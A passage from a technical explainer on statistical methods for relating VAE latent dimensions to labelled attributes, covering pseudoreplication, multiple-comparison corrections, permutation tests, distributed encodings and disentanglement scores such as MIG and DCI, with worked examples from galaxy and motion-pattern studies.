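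Pseudoreplication is the practice of counting related observations as independent samples. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats from a population with a mean of 50, each measured ten times. A test of whether the population mean is 50 gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ if the 20 measurements are treated as independent, and 0.287 if each rat's measurements are averaged first. Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent, which did not report enough detail to tell.

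How much the error matters depends on how similar the members of a group are. The intraclass correlation c measures this as the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups. With k images from each simulation, the images are worth about as much as

n_eff = n / [1 + (k − 1) c_z c_a]

independent samples, where c_z and c_a are the intraclass correlations of the dimension and the attribute. For the dust-to-gas ratio, c_a is 1. If dimension 20 also takes the same value for every view of a disk, c_z is 1 too, and the 10,500 images are worth 700 samples. If the dimension varies a good deal with tilt and rotation, so that c_z is 0.3, they are worth about 2,020. Mahmud and colleagues do not report c_z, but the possibilities lead to very different conclusions:

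| Independent samples | p-value of r = 0.067 | r that would give p = 5 × 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.07 |
| 2,020 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 700 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The last column shows why a p-value has to be reported with its sample size. If the same p-value, 5 × 10⁻¹², had come from 70 independent disks, the correlation would have been a strong 0.71.

A simpler remedy is to average each simulation's latent values and correlate the 700 averages with the 700 labels. The p-value is about the same as with the formula, but r can change because averaging removes much of the variation due to tilt and rotation. With c_z at 0.3, the correlation would rise from 0.067 to 0.11, which is still weak but is the better figure for a researcher studying the disks rather than the images.

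Besides using p-values, Mahmud and colleagues varied the dimensions most strongly correlated with the four plotted properties and inspected the decoded images. Moving dimension 29, which they had chosen for its correlation with viscosity, blurred the rings, as stronger turbulence should. This evidence is more direct than p-values, although they judged the images by eye. They show no such images for dimension 20.

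### Testing many dimensions at once

The plots for the four properties contain 32 × 4 = 128 p-values. If every dimension were unrelated to every property and the images were independent, an average of 6.4 p-values (5 per cent) would still fall below the line at 0.05, and at least one almost certainly would.

Related images produce many more false positives. If each dimension had a constant value within a simulation, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 1/√700 = 0.038. Treating the 10,500 images as independent gives a threshold of 0.019, half that standard deviation, so 61 per cent of unrelated pairs would exceed it, giving about 78 false positives among the 128. With c_z at 0.3 there would be about 50. Lazic cites a similar calculation for two groups of ten observations, in which an intraclass correlation of 0.3 raises the false positive rate from 5 to 37 per cent.

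The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 128 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.0004, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.035 for 10,500 independent samples and 0.13 for 700. This keeps the probability of any false positive in the whole table below 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/128, and accepts the correlations up to and including that one. On average, at most 5 per cent of the accepted correlations are false positives, provided that the tests are independent or positively related. Neither correction fixes p-values that are wrong because the samples are related.

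### The largest correlation that noise produces

Researchers usually pick out the dimension that correlates most strongly with an attribute, so they need to know how strongly the best of m unrelated dimensions would correlate with it by chance.

The calculation starts from a single dimension. For unrelated, normally distributed variables, r² follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. Its average is 1/(n − 1). With more than a few dozen samples, r is therefore close to a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the probability that |r| exceeds some value t is at most about e^(−nt²/2). Among m dimensions, the expected number that exceed t is at most m times as large. It falls to one when m e^(−nt²/2) = 1, that is, when

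t = √(2 ln m / n).

For 32 dimensions and 500 samples, the formula gives 0.12, which is slightly above the typical maximum. If the dimensions are independent, the largest of the 32 correlations averages about 0.105 and exceeds 0.14 one time in twenty. A largest correlation of 0.12 is therefore unremarkable, but 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce. The maximum grows slowly with the number of dimensions, so even for 512 dimensions the formula gives only 0.16.

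Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, propose the 90th or 95th percentile of this maximum as the baseline that a finding must exceed. Their example uses gene data from 90 people. A selection procedure picked 25 of more than 47,000 measurements of gene activity, and a regression on those 25 predicted the activity of another gene with a correlation of 0.92. If all those measurements were independent of each other and unrelated to that gene, the best single one would still reach a correlation of about 0.44 by chance, and the best combination of 25 would correlate much more strongly. The same problem arises when someone selects several latent dimensions and then reports how well they jointly fit the attribute on the same data.

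### Does the ratio of dimensions to samples matter?

Joshi and colleagues used their encoder that returns random numbers to measure how high the MCC, the average correlation after one-to-one matching, can get by chance. With as many dimensions as attributes, the encoder scored about 0.3 when the ratio of dimensions to samples, m/n, was 0.1, 0.83 when it was 0.5, and 0.95 when it was 1. They conclude that the MCC is unreliable whenever m/n exceeds 0.1, and they derive the expression √(2 ln m / n) to explain why.

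But the formula does not support the rule. It depends on ln m divided by n, so increasing both numbers in proportion leaves the ratio unchanged and lowers the noise:

| Dimensions m | Samples n | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The rule would reject the last case, where noise produces the smallest correlations, and accept the first, where it produces the largest.

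The score of 0.83 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. The predictions that Joshi and colleagues list beside their observed scores match ten dimensions, which implies only 20 samples at a ratio of 0.5. The formula then gives 0.48, although the true average of the largest of ten chance correlations is about 0.42. An MCC cannot exceed the average of the largest entries in each column, so noise should score no more than that. They attribute the gap partly to the chance distribution having heavier tails in small samples. The t statistic does have heavier tails, but the correlation r cannot exceed 1 and has lighter tails than the normal curve. The gap might arise because they calculated the MCC on only the fifth of the samples they set aside for testing the scores that need a trained predictor, although they do not describe the calculation that way. That would leave four samples, on which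 noise would score around 0.8.

The 0.83 should not be quoted as the general score of noise at m/n = 0.5, whatever produced it. Their other recommendation, to report the score of a random encoder with the same numbers of dimensions, attributes and samples, is sounder. In the same experiments, R² on held-out data stayed close to zero for random encoders at every ratio, because a regression fitted to noise fails on new examples.

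### A permutation test

Random numbers are an imperfect stand-in for a trained encoder, whose dimensions may have skewed distributions or correlate with each other. A permutation test keeps the real latent values and breaks only their connection with the labels. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use one to compare the internal representations of different neural networks, and their procedure carries over to a correlation table:

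1. Calculate the table from the real data and note the largest absolute correlation in it.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, so that each latent vector is paired with the labels of a randomly chosen example. Keep all the labels of one example together.
3. Calculate the whole table again and note its largest absolute correlation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles in which the largest correlation was at least as high as in the real data. Add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

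Adding 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so the p-value cannot be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is low enough for most purposes.

Because step 3 keeps the maximum, any entry of the real table that exceeds the 95th percentile of the 999 maxima is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, the test also accounts for similarity between dimensions. Ten nearly identical dimensions are only slightly more likely than one to produce a large correlation by chance, so the maxima are lower than they would be for ten unrelated dimensions. To test an MCC, one records the MCC of each shuffled table instead of its largest entry.

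The shuffled tables should go through the same selection as the real one. Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of artificial networks from noise, with between 2 and 128 layers, and compared every layer of one with every layer of the other. The highest similarity rose with the number of layers. It still rose when they corrected each comparison separately before taking the maximum, but not when they applied the correction to the maximum itself.

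The correction changed a published conclusion that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between language model capability and one common similarity score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that compares only which examples lie nearest to each other.

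### Shuffling related samples

Shuffling labels freely assumes that, if there were no relation, any example could have had any other example's labels. This doesn't hold for VADER's images, because 15 views of the same disk share one dust-to-gas ratio, and shuffling the labels image by image would give those views different ratios. The shuffled correlations would then be too small, and the test would repeat the error of treating the data as 10,500 independent samples.

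Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, solve the problem by allowing only rearrangements that preserve the relations among the observations. The researcher has to know which samples are related, but not how strongly. If an attribute is constant within a simulation, one exchanges whole simulations, so that all the views of one disk receive the labels of another. Blocks must have the same size and internal structure to be exchangeable, so one would keep an equal number of images from each simulation, or average them first. Tilt varies within a simulation, so to test whether a dimension follows it, one can shuffle the tilt labels only among views of the same disk.

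Recordings over time need similar care because neighbouring frames resemble each other. With many separate recordings, such as the videos of falling objects that Sandilya and colleagues used, one can swap labels between whole videos and keep the frames in order. This also avoids mistaking a dimension that tracks only the time since release for a measure of height. Such a dimension will correlate with height in every video, since all the objects fall, but it will correlate almost as well with the heights from another video, so the null baseline will be high and the dimension will not pass the test. With one long recording, one usually cuts it into blocks much longer than the period over which the values stay similar, then shuffles the blocks. The result is approximate because the blocks remain slightly related where they meet.

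Winkler and colleagues point out that these restrictions can make real effects harder to detect. Four simulations can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, about 0.04, even with a thousand images of each.

### Comparing trained and random networks

A permutation test shows whether the dimensions are related to the attributes, but not whether training created the relation. An untrained encoder with random weights still computes its outputs from the image, so some of them will probably correlate with simple properties such as overall brightness and pass the test.

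*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that partly random networks can be a demanding comparison. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a language model's internal activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they kept part of the network at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of how precisely single features match concepts such as sentiment, they scored 0.69 and 0.72 respectively.

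The features may still be related to sentiment. The language model was fully trained, so its activations already contain such information, and some of the more than 70,000 random features are likely to pick it up. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder discovered the model's own features. For a VAE, the equivalent check is to run the same images through an untrained copy of the encoder and report its correlations next to the trained encoder's.

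### Reporting the size of a correlation

A confidence interval conveys more than a p-value because it gives the range of correlations compatible with the data. The standard method, due to Ronald Fisher, transforms r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for normally distributed data. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and transforms the two limits back. A correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.43 to 0.56 with 500 independent samples, and 0.30 to 0.66 with 70. For VADER's dimension 20, the interval would be 0.05 to 0.09 with 10,500 independent samples and −0.01 to 0.14 with 700. Even the upper limits are small, which the p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹² does not reveal.

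When samples are related, such as images from the same simulation, a bootstrap is safer. One draws as many simulations as the data contain, at random and with replacement, and computes r across all their images. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the r values form the interval.

Neither interval accounts for selection. If a researcher reports the dimension with the highest correlation out of 32, that correlation is likely to be too high, because chance helps put a dimension first. To avoid this, one can use half the data to choose the dimension and record the sign of its correlation, and the other half to estimate r for that dimension alone. With 500 samples and 32 dimensions of pure noise, the chosen dimension would have a correlation of about 0.15 in the first half, but its correlation in the second half would average zero. The ordinary p-value and interval are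 valid in the second half because it involves only one test. Related samples have to stay in the same half, so for VADER one would split the data by simulation rather than by image.

Selecting the dimension on one half of the samples and estimating its correlation on the other half widens the confidence interval. For a correlation of 0.50, the interval is 0.43–0.56 with all 500 samples and 0.40–0.59 with 250. One can also swap the halves and repeat the procedure. If the second run selects a different dimension with a similar correlation, the attribute may not correspond to a single dimension.

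## Why several dimensions correlate with one attribute

A model may encode an attribute completely but divide it among several dimensions, so that each correlates with it only moderately. For example, if four dimensions each correlate with the attribute at 0.5 and do not correlate with each other, each explains a quarter of the attribute's variance, and together they explain all of it.

### Squared correlations add up

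Rescale every latent dimension and the attribute to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A linear regression on all m dimensions then writes the attribute as

a = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_m z_m + e,

where the remainder e has no correlation with any dimension. Taking the covariance of both sides with z₁ isolates b₁. The left side becomes r₁, the correlation between z₁ and the attribute, because covariance and correlation coincide for rescaled variables. On the right side only b₁ survives, since z₁ has a variance of 1 and no covariance with the other terms. Each coefficient therefore equals the corresponding correlation. The predicted part of the attribute has a variance of b₁² + … + b_m², so

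R² = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_m².

If the dimensions determine the attribute exactly, the squares add up to 1. When k dimensions share it equally, each correlates with it at 1/√k:

| Dimensions sharing the attribute | Correlation with each | Share of variance from one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 4% |

In every row, a regression on all the dimensions predicts the attribute perfectly.

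The identity also limits how many uncorrelated dimensions can correlate strongly with the same attribute. Their squared correlations with it cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1/t² of them can have |r| ≥ t. The limit is four dimensions at t = 0.5 and eleven at t = 0.3. If a table shows more than that, some of the dimensions must be correlated with each other.

The latent dimensions of the ordinary autoencoder that Pham and colleagues trained on ellipses had correlations of 0.51, 0.00 and 0.64 with area. If the dimensions were uncorrelated with each other, they would jointly explain 67 per cent of the variance in area. The spread of area across dimensions would then only partly explain why no single dimension correlates more strongly with it, and the remaining third of the variance would be missing or encoded nonlinearly.

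### Rotated axes

The simplest cause of a distributed encoding is a rotation of the latent space. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, imagine a model that describes faces by three numbers: the angle to which the face is turned, the brightness of the skin and the length of the hair. They then rotate the three axes. If the attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlations after the rotation are:

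| Latent dimension | Face angle | Skin brightness | Hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.61 |
| 3 | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Before the rotation, each attribute had a correlation of 1 with its own dimension. After it, no correlation exceeds 0.75, although the squared correlations in each column still add up to 1, apart from rounding. The decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer and produce the same faces.

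Training a plain autoencoder doesn't favour any particular rotation of the latent space, which is why the airfoil models of Tognaccini and colleagues had different axes each time they were trained. Training a VAE does favour some rotations, because its posterior is diagonal. This means that the encoder returns a separate σ for each dimension, so it can make the noise larger or smaller along an axis but cannot stretch it diagonally. The prior doesn't contribute to this effect, since it is equally wide in all directions.

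Rolínek and colleagues show the effect with a decoder that turns two latent values, x and y, into three outputs:

4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y.

Noise in the latent values causes an expected squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²,

where 50 is 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 is 1² + 1² + 1². With the posterior means fixed and both σ small, holding the divergence term of the loss constant amounts to holding the product σₓσᵧ constant. The model can therefore make x more precise only by making y less so. Since noise in x does much more damage, the best choice is to give x only 3/50 of the noise variance of y. The error is then 24.5 times σₓσᵧ.

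If the latent space is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder is adjusted to match, both dimensions strongly affect the output. Neither can then tolerate much noise, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4 times σₓσᵧ. The best rotation is about five degrees from the original axes, where the lowest possible error is 23.2 times σₓσᵧ. At that rotation, changing one dimension moves the three outputs in a direction perpendicular to the movement caused by changing the other.

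This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues prove that a similar result holds locally for nonlinear decoders. Allen derives it differently in *Disentangling Disentanglement* and adds that a diagonal posterior does not guarantee perpendicular effects, but training favours solutions that have them if such solutions exist.

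To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder stretch its noise in any direction. On artificial data with two factors and a linear structure, a score of how well single dimensions match single factors fell from 0.99 to 0.71, the same as for a plain autoencoder. On dSprites (drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts), the unrestricted version scored 0.12, a plain autoencoder 0.09, an ordinary VAE 0.21, and a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence term by a weight β, 0.33. The diagonal posterior helps, but 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 is far from one dimension per attribute.

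The preference disappears when two directions affect the output equally. If x and y both had a coefficient of 50 and perpendicular effects, every rotation would give the same error. An object's horizontal and vertical positions might come close to this, since moving it one pixel right changes a picture about as much as moving it one pixel down. The latent axes could then run diagonally, and each would correlate at 0.71 with both positions.

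Weak regularisation can also make several dimensions correlate with one attribute. The proof assumes that every dimension is either precise or ignored by the decoder, and Rolínek and colleagues note that this may require a suitable β. As β approaches zero, so does the penalty for encoding without noise, and the model behaves more like a plain autoencoder. Even when the mechanism works perfectly, it aligns the axes with the directions that matter for rebuilding the image, which may not match the labelled attributes.

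### Dimensions that repeat each other

Squared correlations no longer add up to R² when dimensions correlate with each other. For two dimensions with a correlation of c between them,

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2c r₁r₂) / (1 − c²).

Suppose two latent dimensions each correlate with galaxy size at 0.7 and with each other at 0.9. The squares of their correlations with size add up to 0.98, but a linear regression of size on both dimensions has an R² of only 0.52. Since one dimension alone explains 49 per cent of the variance in size, the other adds about 3 percentage points.

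The sum can also be too low. If both dimensions correlate with size at 0.5 and with each other at −0.5, the squares add up to 0.5, yet size is exactly z₁ + z₂ and R² is 1. For any number of dimensions, the formula is

R² = rᵀC⁻¹r,

where r is the attribute's column of the correlation table and C contains the correlations among the dimensions. A paper that prints both therefore lets its readers calculate R² for themselves.

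The VAE loss discourages storing the same information in two active dimensions. A dimension that matches the prior overall and has a posterior variance of 0.04 adds 1.61 to the loss. An equally precise copy would add another 1.61 and let the decoder average two noisy readings, which halves the noise variance. Lowering the original dimension's variance to 0.02 has the same benefit and adds only 0.35.

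This penalty has little effect on passive dimensions, because a very small copy adds almost nothing to the divergence. Consistent with this, Bonheme and Grzes found that passive dimensions correlate highly with others in the posterior means. In a plain autoencoder, nothing penalizes copies of any size.

### Composite attributes and angles

Sometimes the model has separated the image into sensible parts, and the attribute combines several of them. Suppose one dimension sets the light from a galaxy's disk and another sets the light from its central bulge. If the two vary equally and independently, each correlates with total brightness at 0.71. The decoder needs both dimensions to draw the right amount of light in each place, so the imperfect correlation doesn't make either one a poor copy of brightness.

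Which dimensions correlate with an attribute depends largely on how the researcher chose to describe the examples. Vafaii, Yates and Butts, in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, trained models on the patterns of motion that reach the eye when an observer moves. They described the observer's velocity by its components along three perpendicular axes, but could just as well have used speed and direction. Dimensions that follow one description linearly will follow the other less well. The researchers found latent dimensions that were equally informative about all three components, as expected of a dimension that tracks overall speed.

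A model usually needs more than one dimension to represent an angle. Pictures of an object at 1 degree and at 359 degrees look almost identical, so a continuous encoder gives them almost identical latent values. A single dimension that increased through the full rotation would have to jump back at the end. Two dimensions can avoid the jump by placing each angle θ on a circle, with sin θ on one dimension and cos θ on the other.

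The sine and cosine together determine the angle θ exactly, but their absolute correlations with it are only 0.78 and 0, as the earlier example showed. Sine and cosine are uncorrelated when the angles are evenly spread, so regressing θ on both gives an R² of 0.78² = 0.61. A linear regression on the full latent vector therefore also understates what the model has encoded. The R² becomes 1 if the researcher predicts sin θ and cos θ instead of θ.

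Attributes without this circular structure can also split across dimensions. Shi observed that finely graded attributes, such as horizontal position in dSprites, sometimes occupied more than one dimension, while attributes with only a few values, such as shape and scale, tended to share one. Shi's training method favoured dimensions that take varied values, and a dimension that combines shape with scale takes more values than one that encodes either alone.

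### Galaxy size in 35 dimensions

*Deciphering galaxy images using machine vision* (Howie, Cheng and Baugh, 2025) gives an unusually thorough example of a distributed encoding. The team used images of 3,548 galaxies from EAGLE, a simulation of how galaxies form. Disk-dominated galaxies made up 82 per cent of these, so they added rotated copies of the rarer types, bringing the total to 8,684 images. They trained a VAE with 35 latent dimensions on the images 25 times, with different random starting weights each time.

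Howie and colleagues compared the dimensions with several measurements that astronomers make on galaxy images. One was the half-light radius, the radius containing half of a galaxy's light, which is used as a measure of its size. Another was the Sérsic index, which describes how sharply the light concentrates towards the centre and is typically higher for bulges than for disks. They used distance correlation, which also detects curved relations, and counted a dimension as strongly related to an attribute if the coefficient was at least 0.3.

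By this count, about 14.5 ± 1 of the 35 dimensions were strongly related to the half-light radius, and about 6 to the Sérsic index. Some dimensions were related to several measurements.

The figure of 14.5 is too high for uncorrelated dimensions. For normally distributed variables, distance correlation never exceeds |r|, so a distance correlation of 0.3 implies an |r| of at least 0.3, and at most eleven uncorrelated dimensions can correlate that strongly with one attribute. The real distributions are only roughly normal, but Howie and colleagues got similar results with Pearson's r and describe the dimensions as strongly intercorrelated.

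They give two reasons for the overlap. Many of the measurements are related to one another, which the next section discusses, and an ordinary VAE is not designed to separate factors. They also suggest that an attribute may be a composite of features that different dimensions encode. If one dimension mainly produces disks and another mainly produces bulges, a spiral galaxy will have a high value on the disk dimension and a low one on the bulge dimension, and an elliptical galaxy will have the reverse. Both dimensions will then correlate with the Sérsic index, although neither encodes the index itself.

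This explanation is plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and they did not identify two such dimensions. It also fits the Sérsic index better than it fits size, which has more than twice as many related dimensions.

Some of the correlated dimensions may be passive, meaning that they barely vary. Howie and colleagues report that some dimensions with standard deviations of 0.01 or less still correlated with the measurements. Such dimensions can be included in the count of 14.5 even though they have a negligible effect on the decoded image. Repeating the count with only the active dimensions would show how many passive ones it includes.

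Weak regularisation is a less likely cause than the team's β of 0.0001 suggests, because they averaged the reconstruction error over the pixels of a 256 × 256 image and the divergence over the 35 dimensions. The usual VAE loss sums both terms, and the equivalent weight there is about 0.2, or about 0.6 if the three colours of a pixel count separately. That is weaker than the standard weight of 1, but it should still align the dimensions with particular axes to some extent.

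### What principal component analysis changed

Howie and colleagues then applied PCA to the latent vectors, which replaces the 35 dimensions with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by variance. The team kept the 10 to 12 components that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variance and dropped the rest. Only two of the components they kept, give or take one, were strongly related to the half-light radius, and about as many to the Sérsic index.

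In one training run that the team illustrates, the first two components had distance correlations of 0.62 and 0.47 with the half-light radius, a measure of galaxy size, and the third had a correlation of 0.69 with the Sérsic index. Across runs, the first component usually correlated with size, but no particular component consistently correlated with the Sérsic index. The galaxy's axis ratio and orientation remained spread over many components.

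The result shows that much of the spread came from the choice of coordinates. A rotation preserves information, so if two rotated dimensions contain most of what the vector encodes about size, the original 35 did too. But part of the fall from 14.5 to 2 was inevitable, because PCA left only 10 to 12 components. PCA also makes the components uncorrelated, so at most eleven could have had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.3 with size.

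The components are combinations of latent dimensions that the researchers calculated afterwards, so the result does not show that the VAE itself had a dimension for size. PCA chooses components by variance, not meaning, and variance did little to distinguish them here because most accounted for roughly a tenth of the total. When variances are nearly equal, small differences between trainings can rotate the components among themselves, which might be why the Sérsic index moved from one component to another. Size was more consistent, which suggests that its direction had slightly more variance than the others in most trainings.

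Howie and colleagues found that galaxy size correlates with the component that has the highest variance, and they conclude that the VAE prioritises size when it reconstructs a galaxy. This inference is doubtful because they measured the variance of the latent values. The loss pushes every active dimension towards the same total variance of 1, whether the dimension alters the whole image or a small part of it. Establishing priority would require measuring how much the decoded images change as each component varies.

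How an attribute is spread across dimensions also depends on the training examples. When the team trained separate models on each type of galaxy, size correlated mainly with the first component for disk-dominated galaxies, but most strongly with the second for bulge-dominated ones. In the intermediate group, the Sérsic index correlated most noticeably with the fourth, sixth and ninth components.

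### Distinguishing a spread-out attribute from a missing one

An attribute that correlates weakly with every dimension may be spread across several of them or absent from the latent space. Predicting the attribute from all the dimensions together and measuring R² on held-out data usually distinguishes the two cases.

The held-out data are essential because a regression on m unrelated dimensions, fitted to n samples, has an average R² of m/(n − 1) on those same samples. With 1,000 samples, 420 unrelated dimensions would appear to explain 42 per cent of the variance.

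Vafaii and colleagues report both single correlations and joint R² for the same models, so the two measures can be compared directly. Eleven factors determined each of their simulated motion patterns: two coordinates for the point the observer is looking at, three components of the observer's velocity, and six numbers for the position and velocity of a moving object. They compared an ordinary VAE with a hierarchical one, in which the latent dimensions form 21 groups of 20 and each group's distribution depends on the groups before it.

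The best single dimension of the hierarchical model had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the horizontal coordinate of the point of gaze, compared with 0.34 for the best dimension of the ordinary VAE. Both models had 420 dimensions, so neither had more to choose from. With 75,000 test examples, the best of 420 unrelated dimensions would correlate at only about 0.013, so chance does not explain either result.

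The two models may still have differed in how many dimensions were active, because a higher β tends to leave more dimensions passive. Vafaii and colleagues chose the β that gave each model the best linear predictions, which was 0.15 for the hierarchical model and 1.5 for the ordinary VAE.

The ordinary VAE encoded most of the information about the coordinate but spread it across many dimensions. The joint R² for the coordinate was 0.99 in the hierarchical model and 0.83 in the ordinary VAE. The squared correlations for the best single dimension were 0.83 and 0.12, a sevenfold difference. If the ordinary VAE's dimensions were uncorrelated, at least eight of them must have shared the coordinate, because none explained more than 12 per cent of its variance.

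The ordinary VAE's joint R² was 0.45 or lower for all six of the moving object's factors, while the hierarchical model's was at least 0.68. When Vafaii and colleagues generated new motion patterns with the ordinary VAE, the objects were absent. No single dimension captured the object's factors either, and in this case most of the information was missing.

A linear regression can give a low joint R² even when the latent vector contains information about the attribute, as the example of the angle showed. If a nonlinear regression does much better, as it did for the durations in the lane-change model of Mammen and colleagues, the vector encodes the attribute nonlinearly.

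Plotting R² against the number of dimensions used is also useful. The plot starts with the best single dimension, then at each step adds whichever one improves the prediction most, until all are included. The choice of dimensions should use the training data, and R² should come from the held-out data. If an attribute has a dimension of its own, the curve jumps at the first step and then stays flat. If it is spread evenly over four uncorrelated dimensions, the curve climbs through 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 to 1. An exact copy of a dimension already chosen leaves R² unchanged, although it can raise a count of high correlations.

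### Gap scores

Several scores measure how much an attribute depends on a single dimension. The separated attribute predictability score, or SAP, takes the difference between how well the best and second-best single dimensions predict the attribute. For a continuous attribute, this is the largest r² between the attribute and any dimension, minus the second largest. The mutual information gap, or MIG, does the same with mutual information and divides the difference by the attribute's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. Each score is the average of these results over all attributes.

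Dividing by the attribute's entropy is meant to keep the MIG between 0 and 1. A continuous attribute has no natural entropy for this purpose, so researchers have to sort its values into bins. Finer bins raise the entropy and can lower the score, which makes MIGs hard to compare between papers that use different bins.

A gap of zero is ambiguous. If two uncorrelated dimensions each correlate with size at 0.71, the gap is zero and together they determine size completely. The gap is also zero when each correlates with size at only 0.05, although they then contain almost no information about it. A gap score should therefore always appear next to the joint R².

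A rotation can turn a high mutual information gap (MIG) into a low one. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, therefore search for the best direction for each attribute before they calculate the MIG. They hold one attribute, such as the colour of an object, at a fixed value, let all the others vary, and encode the resulting images. They then find the direction in which the latent vectors vary least, which should follow colour because only colour was held fixed. They repeat this for many fixed values, combine the results into one direction per attribute, and calculate the MIG along these directions instead of the original axes.

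Tests of the method used 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes with six known factors, and models with six latent dimensions. The average MIG rose from 0.08 to 0.67 for the AVAE, a relative of the VAE whose encoder adds no noise, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for an ordinary VAE. The AVAE had separated the factors fairly well, but along rotated axes, so its usual score was low. Rotation explains very little of the ordinary VAE's low score, so its factors must overlap or curve in ways that a straight direction cannot separate.

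The search uses the labels, so a high score along the new directions shows that a researcher who knows the factors can find them in the latent space. A researcher without labels would still have only the original axes to work with.

### Completeness and the DCI scores

A gap depends on only two dimensions, so it cannot distinguish an attribute shared by two from one shared by twenty. The DCI scheme uses all of them. Its three scores are disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and completeness is the one that measures spread. One first fits a regression to predict the attribute and works out how important each dimension is to the prediction. Vafaii and colleagues do this by shuffling one dimension at a time and recording how much worse the prediction becomes. Dividing each importance by the total gives weights p₁, …, p_D that add up to 1, and

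completeness = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln D,

where D is the number of latent dimensions. The score is 1 if a single dimension does all the work and 0 if all D contribute equally.

The completeness score depends on the model's total number of dimensions, D. An attribute spread evenly over k of them has a completeness of 1 − ln k / ln D. With k = 8, that is 0.66 in a model with 420 dimensions and 0 in a model with eight. The score is therefore safest for comparing models with the same number of dimensions, as Vafaii and colleagues did when they found that VAEs without a hierarchy spread single factors over many dimensions.

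Disentanglement uses the same formula for each dimension, with weights over the attributes, and is high if the dimension helps to predict only one attribute. Informativeness measures how good the prediction is, and with a linear regression it amounts to the joint R².

### The diagnostics on the galaxy table

The invented table of four dimensions and three galaxy attributes, from the section on computing correlations, shows how these measures complement each other. If the four dimensions are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with an attribute add up to the joint R² and are proportional to the importances that shuffling would give.

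| Attribute | Best single r² | Joint R² | Gap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Elongation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Brightness | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Elongation has a dimension of its own, since z3 alone explains nearly as much of its variance as all four dimensions together. Size and brightness have similar values in the first column but different values in the others. The model encodes size fairly well, with a joint R² of 0.70, but divides it almost equally between z1 and z2, which leaves a gap of only 0.08. As dimensions are added, R² for size rises from 0.38 to 0.69 and then levels off. For brightness, adding the other three dimensions to z1 raises R² only from 0.34 to 0.40. The remaining 60 per cent of the variance in brightness is either missing from the dimensions or encoded nonlinearly, and a linear regression could not recover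 it even if the axes were rotated.

The dimension z1 is also not specific to either attribute. It contributes to predicting both size and brightness, and its disentanglement score is 0.33.

These figures depend on the dimensions being uncorrelated. If z1 and z2 correlated at 0.5 and their correlations with size stayed the same, they would jointly explain 46 per cent of the variance in size instead of 69. So one should check the correlations among the dimensions before adding up squares.

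The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not make these distinctions, so it fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 when Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over ten dimensions instead of two. A linear encoding spread evenly over ten uncorrelated dimensions would score even lower, with a correlation of 0.32 for each attribute.

The DCI disentanglement score stayed near 1 for the same encoders, because each dimension still encoded only one factor. But for encoders that mixed all the factors linearly, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as Joshi and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 1.5 to 10 per factor, even though the factors were as mixed as before.

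## When the labelled attributes are correlated with each other

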